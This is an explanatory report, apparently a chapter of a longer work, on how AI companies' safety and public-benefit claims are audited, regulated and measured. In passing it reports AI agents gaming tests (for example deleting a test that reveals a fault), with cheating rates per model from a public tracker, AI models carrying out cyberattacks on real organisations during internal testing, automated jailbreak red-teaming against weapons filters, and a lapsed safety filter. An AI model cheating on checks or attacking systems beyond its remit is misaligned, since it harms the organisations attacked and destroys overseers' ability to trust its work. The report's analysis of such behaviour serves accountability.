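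On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise on board review is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

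These dates are easy to check, but a company could meet them without learning much about its models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also does not define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound, because the accord would allow a company to hire the firm that helped design its controls.

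Still, the accord brings back outside audits, which California's lawmakers removed from SB 53, and it applies to ordinary corporations as well as PBCs. Its main weakness as a disclosure measure is that the auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers involves publishing their findings.

### How a published claim creates liability

A company can ignore the accord without breaking any law, but it may break several laws if it falsely announces that it has hired an independent auditor. The same risk applies to any false claim it publishes about safety or public benefit, even if it was not required to make the claim.

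In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Suppose that Brightwater AI, the imaginary PBC, says on its website that it tests every model for dangerous hacking skills before release, but skips the test once to meet a launch date. Customers who chose Brightwater for its testing would have good grounds for complaint. They would have almost nothing to disprove if the website had said only that Brightwater "cares deeply about safety".

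CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC was investigating possible consumer-protection violations and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena lets the agency compare a company's published statements with its internal records, which ordinary readers of a benefit report cannot do. It does not establish that the company deceived anyone.

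States have their own powers to investigate and sue AI companies. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to its *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The same office negotiated OpenAI's duty to publish an annual report on its mission, so OpenAI's lawyers will know that whatever the company writes about safety in that report may reach its opponent in court.

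Securities law protects investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids material misstatements, and omissions that make other statements misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. The rule covers both private and listed companies, but anyone suing under it must show intent or, in most courts, recklessness. Listed companies have stricter duties. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Investors can now sue it over a material misstatement in its registration statement without proving intent, and it must file annual and quarterly reports.

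These rules can apply to documents that look more like public relations than finance. In 2019 a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The commission later sued Vale (*SEC Charges Brazilian Mining Company with Misleading Investors about Safety Prior to Deadly Dam Collapse*, 2022). The evidence included sustainability reports in which Vale said that it followed the strictest international practices and that all its dams had been certified as stable. Vale settled in 2023 for about $56 million. An AI company could face a similar suit if its benefit report made similar assurances about its safety tests.

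The protection is limited because a fact is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A model could seriously harm strangers without much affecting the finances of a company worth over a trillion dollars. Listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, but this rule concerns attacks that compromise their own systems and data, and would not clearly apply if one of their models broke into someone else's. American courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague claims of virtue because no reasonable investor relies on them. This gives companies another reason to keep their statements general, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have done in their safety frameworks.

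### Compliance frameworks and voluntary ones

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so each specific promise in it carries a legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both have fuller safety policies that predate the law, and each has since written a separate framework for regulators.

OpenAI's older policy is its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, meant to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the newer one was weaker in four respects:

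| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging thresholds and safeguards | Responsibility of a named internal group | Not assigned to that group |
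| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |

The last difference is the most troubling, because the Hugging Face hack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally.

Anthropic made the same division earlier. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025), it introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain as a voluntary policy that sets out what Anthropic considers best practice, even beyond what the law requires. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, objects that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Calvin also signed Not For Private Gain's report, so the criticisms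 of the two companies are not independent of each other.

Critics believe the companies moved their most demanding promises out of the document that the state can enforce. The timing at OpenAI is consistent with this view. Critics claimed that its release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 broke California's AI safety law, and the narrower framework appeared three months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends his company's arrangement as necessary for flexibility. This defence has some merit. A developer may need to change its tests as soon as it learns that a model can recognise them, and a company that faced a penalty each time it fell short of its intentions would probably write down fewer of them. Amodei also points out that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

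The companies' motives are hard to establish. A $1 million penalty would matter little to either company, but a court's finding that it had broken its own safety rules might matter more, because customers and other plaintiffs could use that finding. Fear of penalties also doesn't easily explain every weakened commitment. Calvin also criticises Anthropic for dropping, in the third version of its voluntary policy, its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. If the penalty doesn't cover the voluntary policy, as the division assumes, Anthropic must have had some other reason for that change. OpenAI's fuller policy still seems to have had some influence on its conduct, since the company paused some training and evaluation when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability.

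Whatever the motive, a reader now has to consult two documents to learn what each company promises, and the stronger promises are in the one with less legal force. The voluntary document may still have legal consequences. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk wherever they appear. It also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the voluntary policies fairly well, so California could argue that a developer must comply with both documents. OpenAI and Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by listing the voluntary commitments they do not regard as enforceable and giving a reason for each.

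### What a benefit report must still answer

These rules cover only a small part of what "benefits all of humanity" might mean, because they are mostly about preventing severe harm. Neither SB 53 nor the accord would require a company to disclose that its models had put translators out of work or helped chemists find a drug.

| Question | Disclosure laws and the accord | Left for the benefit report |
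|---|---|---|
| How does the company assess and limit catastrophic risk? | Largely answered in published frameworks and transparency reports | How this serves the charter purpose |
| What has gone wrong? | Regulators receive reports of the worst incidents | A public account, including lesser incidents |
| Has the company kept its voluntary promises? | Misleading claims are illegal, but no rule requires a full account | A list of promises kept, changed and broken |
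| Who gains from AI, and who loses? | Not answered | Effects on users, workers and people without access |
| How much of the benefit would have happened without the company? | Not answered | An estimate of its contribution |
| What did the directors do when profit and purpose conflicted? | Not answered | The decisions and the reasons for them |

Section 366 does not strictly require most of the entries in the right-hand column either. Google and Meta do not have to produce a benefit report, and none of these rules requires them to answer the last three questions, though they can.

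## What counts as impact

A company has to decide what to count as impact before it can estimate who gains from its models or how much of the gain would have happened anyway. People who evaluate aid projects and charities have argued about this for decades, and most of their terms also apply to AI.

### From inputs to contribution

An input is what a company puts into an activity, such as money, staff time or computing power. An output is what the company does or delivers, and an outcome is the change that follows in people's lives or the world. The company's contribution is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the company.

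Suppose Brightwater spends $5 million on giving schools free access to a maths tutor built on its model. The $5 million is the input, and the 200,000 pupils with accounts are the output. A year later, their average test score has risen by four points, which is the outcome. But scores also rose by three points in similar schools without the tutor, perhaps because of a new textbook, so Brightwater's contribution is about one point.

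A theory of change is a written account of how the inputs are supposed to lead to the outcome. Brightwater's might be that pupils log in, practise with the tutor instead of copying its answers, understand the subject better as a result, and still understand it when they sit an exam without the tutor. Any of these steps could fail, so the company needs to measure each one. If it counted only accounts, it couldn't tell whether pupils were learning algebra or having the tutor do their homework.

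*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes an audit in which outside auditors interview the people behind an AI project about its theory of change, among other things. Züger, State and Winter developed the audit because many projects that promote AI "for good" are never evaluated for their actual effects. They also draw on earlier criteria under which a project should explain publicly why its AI system outperforms the alternatives. A company that tried to explain this would already be thinking about its contribution.

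Companies tend to report outputs because they can count them easily and early. Anthropic's benefit report, for example, mentions that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. That is useful to know, but the outcome that matters is whether fewer people catch Ebola, which is much harder to find out.

### The five dimensions of impact

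The Impact Management Project, a forum of investors and companies, tried to define what an account of impact should contain. It consulted more than a thousand participants in the field, according to the Global Impact Investing Network (GIIN) guide *IRIS+ and the Five Dimensions of Impact*. The project chose five dimensions, which are now part of the Impact Management Platform's *Impact Management Norms*. The table applies them to Brightwater's tutor.

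| Dimension | Question | Brightwater's maths tutor |
|---|---|---|
| What | What is the outcome, and how important is it to the people who experience it? | Better maths, which may decide whether a struggling pupil finishes school |
| Who | Who experiences it, and how underserved were they? | Pupils whose school has no maths teacher, or pupils who already had a private tutor |
| How much | How many people does it reach, how deeply and for how long? | 200,000 pupils and four points, which may or may not last until the next year |
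| Contribution | What would have happened anyway? | Three of the four points |
| Risk | How likely is it that the impact will differ from what the company expects? | Pupils may copy answers, or the tutor may teach them a wrong method |

The Government Outcomes Lab at Oxford defines "risk" unusually broadly, as the likelihood that the impact will turn out differently than expected. This includes the possibility that nobody uses the tutor, as well as the catastrophes that AI safety researchers worry about.

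The scheme suits a product with one purpose better than a general-purpose model, which people use for thousands of things. A developer would have to answer the five questions separately for each of its model's main uses, and also for the people who lose out. For example, some private tutors may have lost pupils to Brightwater, and a table that covered only the children would leave those tutors out.

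### A formula for net impact

The same ideas can be put into a formula:

**Net impact = Σ over affected groups of [ weight × (outcome with the company − outcome without it) ]**

The symbol Σ means "add up". For each group of people, the company takes the actual outcome, subtracts the outcome if the company didn't exist, and multiplies the difference by a weight for how important it is. If a group is worse off because of the company, the difference is negative and reduces the total. When the company is unsure about an outcome, it can use an average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

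Nobody can observe two of the formula's terms. One is the outcome without the company, though a good comparison group, such as the schools that did not have the tutor, can come close to it. The other is the weight, which is a value judgment. For example, no experiment can determine how many points on children's tests are worth one human tutor's lost income.

### Thirty-three thousand software flaws

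Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* says that cyberdefenders directed Claude to find more than 33,000 critical- and high-severity flaws in widely used software "before attackers could exploit them". This figure measures output. The public benefits from finding a flaw only if someone confirms that it is real and tells the software's maintainers, the maintainers write a patch, and users install it. The flaw must also be one that an attacker would probably have exploited without the patch.

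Most of the flaws come from Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source code added 5,500. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high. Anthropic says this is probably an undercount because only some of its partners answered its survey. It expects the "true impact" to be at least five times higher, though a count of flaws does not by itself measure impact.

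Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 33,000 flaws have been patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that they can measure only the open-source part of the project, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find flaws in their own products and fix them quietly. The open-source part produced about 4% of the verified flaws. Anthropic (2026) tracks it on a public dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity.

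| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about one in eight of the flaws that they were told about. (Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so the rows are not strictly subsets of one another.)

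According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "confirmed" flaws include ones that someone had already reported and ones that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Severity ratings also change when flaws are checked. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a check of 1,752 flaws that its model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were high or critical, so a count based on the model's ratings would have been 60% too high. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable proxy for impact than the number of confirmed flaws, so it is odd that the benefit report leads with flaws found.

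The low number of patches has drawn criticism. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had given three explanations in May: many reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period; it was probably overlooking unannounced patches; and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to send reports more slowly. The first explanation was weaker by November, because the 90 days had passed for any flaw reported before August.

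Still, the one-in-eight rate should not be applied to Glasswing's partners, because they are mostly fixing their own code with paid staff, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it found in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic has already asked some partners how many flaws they found, so it could ask the same partners how many they have fixed.

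### What would have happened anyway

Even a complete count of patches would not give Anthropic's contribution. The figures in this example are invented:

- Claude finds 1,000 flaws.
- Experts confirm that 700 of them are real.
- Maintainers patch 400.
- They would have patched 250 of those 400 anyway, because another researcher or a rival's model would have found them.

The contribution is 400 − 250 = 150 patched flaws, before subtracting any harms. A company that advertised the 1,000 would overstate it nearly sevenfold. Harms could well lower the figure. If sorting through the 300 false reports kept maintainers from fixing 40 equally serious flaws, the net contribution would be 110.

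This sum is too crude in at least two ways. It leaves out the benefit of fixing flaws sooner. If Claude's reports led maintainers to patch the 250 flaws six months earlier than they otherwise would have, users gained six months of protection from each. The sum also counts all flaws equally. Mythos found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Fixing it may have done more good than fixing a hundred obscure bugs.

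Everything then depends on the 250, and some evidence suggests that the real equivalent is large. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run of the company's cyber model validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already discussing a third of these flaws in public. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how researchers at Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Wiz found the same flaw independently.

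Anthropic logs its open-source findings in a public ledger, and its glossary defines a duplicate there as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore don't show what other people would have found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by a security vendor, counts 1,654 duplicates and links them to the danger that others will find and fix a flaw while Anthropic's report waits. The duplicates are a reason to doubt the totals, and Anthropic lowered three of the totals in November as a result.

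VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the flaws were of much use to attackers. That may be right, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the dangerous flaws in time, so it is weak evidence of whether the project was useful.

Anthropic could get a better estimate from the flaws still waiting for a patch. If it recorded how many of them someone else also reported before the patch, it would have a rough rate of independent discovery, which it could apply to the flaws that maintainers had already patched.

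### A practice that rivals copy

Some of the best results of a careful company's work may be changes in how its competitors behave. Anthropic treats this as part of its purpose, since one of the five goals in its report is that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law". According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also says it discloses failures of its own safeguards partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

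If Brightwater invented a test that catches dangerous models before release, and four rivals adopted it within a year, an indicator that compared Brightwater with its rivals would show its lead disappearing just as its work was doing the most good. The formula handles this better because it counts the rivals' safer models in the outcome with Brightwater. But the company can claim only the changes that its rivals would not have made without it, and a new law or a frightening accident might have led them to the same test. Brightwater would have a fairly good case if the rivals cited its work or copied the details of its method, and a poor one if similar tests merely appeared later. TNW notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures, so there is little sign yet that this practice has spread.

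Shared credit causes another problem, as the PHP flaw shows. Calif and Wiz would each have reported the flaw without the other. Subtracting what would have happened anyway therefore gives each a contribution of zero, although the flaw might still be open if both had been absent. The sensible course is to give each company part of the credit and to say so. Otherwise, a group of companies could all report zero for something they achieved together, or each claim all of it.

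### The replacement argument

A frontier lab can use the same subtraction to defend its existence. It might say that if it stopped building powerful models, a less careful lab would take over its customers, staff and investors, and the world would be more dangerous. The "outcome without the company" then includes the harm done by the less careful lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first lab's models do 10 units of harm a year and its replacement's would do 15. The first lab's net impact is +5, even though its models do harm.

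The conclusion follows if the assumption about the replacement is true. If dangerous AI would exist even without a lab, the lab should not compare itself with a world free of dangerous AI. But a lab may add to the competition rather than just fill a place in it. If its presence makes its rivals hurry, and they do 8 more units of harm as a result, its net impact falls from +5 to −3. Several labs could sincerely make the replacement argument at once while the total danger grew.

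A lab that assumes others would have caused its harms anyway has to assume that they would have produced its benefits too, unless it can explain the difference. For example, Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos. If so, those models would eventually have found many of the same software flaws, and these belong with the 250 in the example above.

Labs can test part of the argument. When Anthropic wrote that post, it was holding Mythos back from general release because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards. A lab in that position could record how long a rival took to release a model with similar abilities, and how well the rival protected it. A poorly protected model released within weeks would support the replacement argument. If no rival released a similar model for a year, the lab's restraint would have delayed general access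 to those abilities by a year. In either case, a positive net impact would not excuse the lab from responsibility for the harm its own models did.

### A benefit now and a risk later

The abilities that let a model find software flaws for defenders also let it find them for attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. A yearly report that counted patches but ignored possible later attacks would show a steady benefit until the year those attacks happened.

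When a company opens a mine that it will one day have to clean up, accountants record the expected cost long before anyone pays it. An AI company could likewise record the risk of later harm in the same year as the benefit that comes with it. Suppose releasing a model brings 100 units of benefit this year and a 1% chance of 20,000 units of harm over the next decade. The expected harm is 200 units, so the net impact is −100. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is 20 units and the net impact is +80.

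These numbers are also invented, but real estimates of catastrophic risk can easily differ by more than a factor of ten. In this example, that is enough to change the release's estimated effect from harmful to beneficial. The later effect may also be good, since a flaw that maintainers patch today will be gone when attackers have stronger models. An honest company would often have to report a range from clearly negative to clearly positive.

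### One total or separate indicators

A company can report its impact as a single figure, or as a set of separate indicators with an explanation of how they fit together. Some methods are designed to produce a single figure. Social return on investment converts outcomes into money, deducts what would have happened anyway and divides the result by the amount invested, so a $1 million programme that creates $3 million of social value has a ratio of 3 to 1. Impact-weighted accounts put a monetary value on a company's effects on its workers, its customers and the environment, and use it to adjust the company's profit.

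The best argument for a total is that companies make these trade-offs whether or not they write them down. A board that releases a model knowing it will put some translators out of work has decided that the benefits are worth more than the jobs. To calculate a total, the board has to reveal the weights behind that decision, which critics can then dispute. Separate indicators also make it easy to hide bad news, because a company can put seven rising figures on the first page and the falling one in an appendix. And directors can compare a sum in dollars with the profit forecast when they discuss a decision, while they may acknowledge a page of mixed indicators and then ignore it.

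The best argument against a total is that its sign can depend on the weights. Suppose the company in the earlier example values each of the 150 flaws at $100,000, for a benefit of $15 million, and its models have also put 400 translators out of work. If it values each lost job at $30,000, the harm is $12 million and the net benefit is $3 million. At $40,000, the harm is $16 million, which exceeds the benefit by $1 million. Both values are easy to defend, but a reader who saw only the total would not know that its sign depended on the choice between them.

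A total also lets small benefits cancel out grave harms. If a model saved a hundred million people an hour each, the company could report a large positive figure even if the model had also helped someone carry out a massacre that year. The harm would fall on different people from those who saved time, and the victims would not have agreed to the exchange.

AI uses a great deal of energy and water, but it can also help to save resources or monitor peatlands. Züger and colleagues think these environmental effects can hardly be weighed against each other on a global scale, so they would have evaluators examine each system separately. Their method rates the findings against a catalogue of criteria and presents them in an overview that non-specialists can follow.

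Separate indicators seem better than a single total for a frontier AI company, mainly because the total would depend so heavily on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well. Companies could still report selectively, but Murray's proposal that they keep the same measures for several years would reduce that danger. Totals still make sense within one kind of effect, such as patched flaws of the same severity. Where the board traded one effect against another, the narrative can give the reasoning that a total would have reduced to a number. Brightwater might write that it released a model despite expecting about 400 translators to lose work because it judged the security benefits to be greater, and that it would not have released the model if it had expected 4,000 to lose work.

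## Measuring progress on safety commitments

A safety team's best results are the accidents it prevents, which nobody can count. But a company can publish evidence on whether it did what it promised, how its models behave, what has gone wrong, and how much danger it thinks remains.

### Making a promise checkable

Nobody could show that a company had broken a promise like "We will test our safeguards rigorously." To make it checkable, the company has to name a specific action, who is responsible for it, a date, the evidence it will produce and a criterion for completion. The criterion matters most, because without one the company can decide afterwards what counts as success.

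Anthropic makes promises of this kind in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary safety policy, has a section on the roadmap. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the goals are meant to be "ambitious but achievable", and Anthropic accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic also hopes that a public goal will act as a "forcing function" on the many departments that must work together to meet it.

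One of Anthropic's goals from February 2026 was to have an internal method of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's existing bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards.

| Element | The red-teaming goal |
|---|---|
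| Action | Build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons |
| Owner | The public text names no person or team |
| Date | 1 January 2027 |
| Evidence | A report comparing the internal findings with the bounty findings |
| Test of completion | The internal findings are "more substantial in aggregate" |

The lack of an owner may matter less inside the company, because all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted roadmap.

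Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of the roadmap, the company built an automated system and gave it the same eight questions that bounty participants had received between April and September. The system attacked three generations of filters on each question, for a total of 24 contests. It beat the best human submission in 23 and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

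This is a strong result, and far more informative than a count of tests performed. But the reported comparison covered only the filters for biological weapons, while the goal also covered chemical ones. Anthropic also compared its system with the best single submission on each question, although the goal referred to the participants' collective abilities. A hundred people might together find thirty different weaknesses while the system finds one very serious one. Finally, Anthropic set the test, ran it and judged the result. It has so far published a short summary, with a longer post to follow.

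Finding jailbreaks is also only an output. A company that meets this goal knows more about the weaknesses in its filters, but the filters may be no harder to get past than before. A follow-up goal could set a target for that difficulty, such as the number of hours an expert needs to find a new jailbreak.

### When the goals change

Anthropic's archive preserves the earlier wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, usually with a reason. This makes it harder for the company to quietly rewrite a goal it is about to miss. The archive contains five goals so far.

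| Goal | Original deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Choose experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April; the first phase of one project slipped from May to September |
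| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired on 19 October with some of the work undone |

By a strict count, Anthropic met one or two of these goals on time and as written. Allowing a week's delay raises the count to four. The second count seems fairer because a few days' delay rarely makes anyone less safe, but a company should decide how to count before it knows the results.

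Progress on the goal for Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, is harder to assess. Anthropic had promised to attack its own arguments about alignment thoroughly, and it acknowledges that it did so less extensively than it had intended. It had also promised to check its training data against the constitution regularly. It ran the check, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. Stopping may well have been sensible, but Anthropic has said that it will strive not to weaken goals "because we simply can't execute". The archive lets outsiders ask about such changes, but they cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed its mind or failed to deliver.

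Some of Anthropic's current goals are easier to fail than others. It is due to publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, and anyone will be able to check whether it has. By 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it would fail this goal only by publishing neither. Its main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. Specifying a percentage instead would prevent disagreement about whether 60%, for example, is enough.

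### Process indicators

A process indicator shows whether the company carried out a step it promised, such as a review before each release. Most of the roadmap's goals are of this kind, as are the White House deadlines for hiring auditors. Process indicators are easy to collect and hard to dispute. For example, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can confirm that the second came out within six months of the first.

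A company can have a safety procedure in place and still miss much of what it is for, so an indicator that only records whether the procedure exists can mislead. TNW reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, and the company overlooked the gap. If its indicator had been "Do we filter for biological weapons?", the answer would have been yes throughout. The share of all conversations that passed through the filter would have been a better indicator, because it would have been below 100% from the first day.

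### How models behave

Behavioural indicators measure what models do when someone tests them. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One of its measures is how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat. An agent that cannot fix a fault in a program might, for instance, delete the test that reveals it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

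| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures have a great advantage over most numbers in a benefit report because none of the developers chose the test. They also cover different companies' models on the same scenarios, and Delaware's flexible reporting rules make such comparisons between companies difficult.

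The rates differ nearly eightyfold across the table, and nearly eightfold between the two Google models. A single figure for Google would therefore depend mostly on how many people used each model. A company should report a rate for each of its models and say how widely people use it. A low rate can still produce many failures. If customers ran an agent a million times a day and it cheated as often as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the tests, it would cheat 8,000 times a day.

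An average over 25 scenarios can also hide different patterns. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A developer could probably fix the first model by finding out what was unusual about that scenario. The second would be harder to fix and to trust, because users couldn't tell when it would cheat.

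### Incidents

Incidents can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks on real organisations during internal tests. Together with the Hugging Face hack, these cases changed the public's view of AI agents more than any test score did.

The number of incidents is a poor indicator by itself. It rises when models become more dangerous, but also when more people use them or the company gets better at detecting incidents. Brightwater AI could halve its count by halving the size of the team that looks for incidents. If a board cut managers' bonuses for each reported incident, managers would have a financial incentive to shrink that team.

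A useful incident report would give the severity of each event, the amount of use during which it happened, who discovered it and how long the discovery took. Discovery time is perhaps the best single indicator, since faster is better whatever the number of incidents. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's filter gap lasted eleven months, and a count of known failures would not have included it until someone found it.

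### Estimates of remaining risk

In a risk report, a company uses all this evidence to judge how much severe risk remains after its safeguards. Anthropic published its second, a 186-page report, on 14 August 2026. For each type of risk, the company sets out a threat model, or an account of how the harm could come about. It then identifies the relevant AI models, describes their capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and rates the overall risk, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report also considers future models and makes recommendations for the industry.

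Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models acting in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". It attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The discovery of the filter gap also led it to revise its view of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but was less confident in that rating because models had scored close to the maximum on its best tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, discusses these changes.

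Anthropic raised its own risk ratings three months before selling shares to the public, which a company that wanted only publicity would be unlikely to do. The report also covered Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use heavily and that outsiders would otherwise have known little or nothing about.

But "low" doesn't specify a probability. One reader might take it to mean one chance in a hundred and another one in ten thousand, and neither could compare it with another developer's "moderate". The company could honestly give a range of probabilities instead, since it could make the range as wide as its uncertainty. The evidence behind a rating also matters. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

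Risk reports also go out of date quickly. The August report described the situation on 15 July, and Mowshowitz thinks a month's delay, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, is now a long time.

### What a clean record proves

These estimates are necessary even if a company's models have never caused a catastrophe, because some arithmetic shows that such a record proves little.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in any one year, and assume that it stays the same and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through five is (1 − p)⁵. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which five clean years would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

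(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.549

p ≈ 0.451

Five years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability of up to about 45%. This doesn't mean that 45% is likely. It means that the record alone cannot rule it out by the usual statistical standard. The same calculation for longer records gives:

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly probability compatible with the record |
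|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A company would need about three centuries without a catastrophe to show from its track record alone that its yearly risk of one was below 1%, and most people would consider a 1% yearly risk far too high.

A clean record is good evidence against extreme recklessness, but it does little to distinguish a fairly dangerous company from a safe one. Suppose someone is undecided between a yearly risk of 20% and one of 1%. Five clean years have a 33% chance of happening in the first case and a 95% chance in the second, so they would roughly triple the odds that the lower figure is right. Someone undecided between 1% and 0.1% would learn almost nothing, because the chances of a clean record are 95% and 99.5%.

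Combining several companies' records helps less than it seems to. Five developers with five clean years each have 25 between them, which lowers the limit to about 11%, but only if all five carry the same risk and that risk stays constant. The second assumption is even more doubtful than the first. A model from 2022 could not have broken into another company's systems, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about a model that can.

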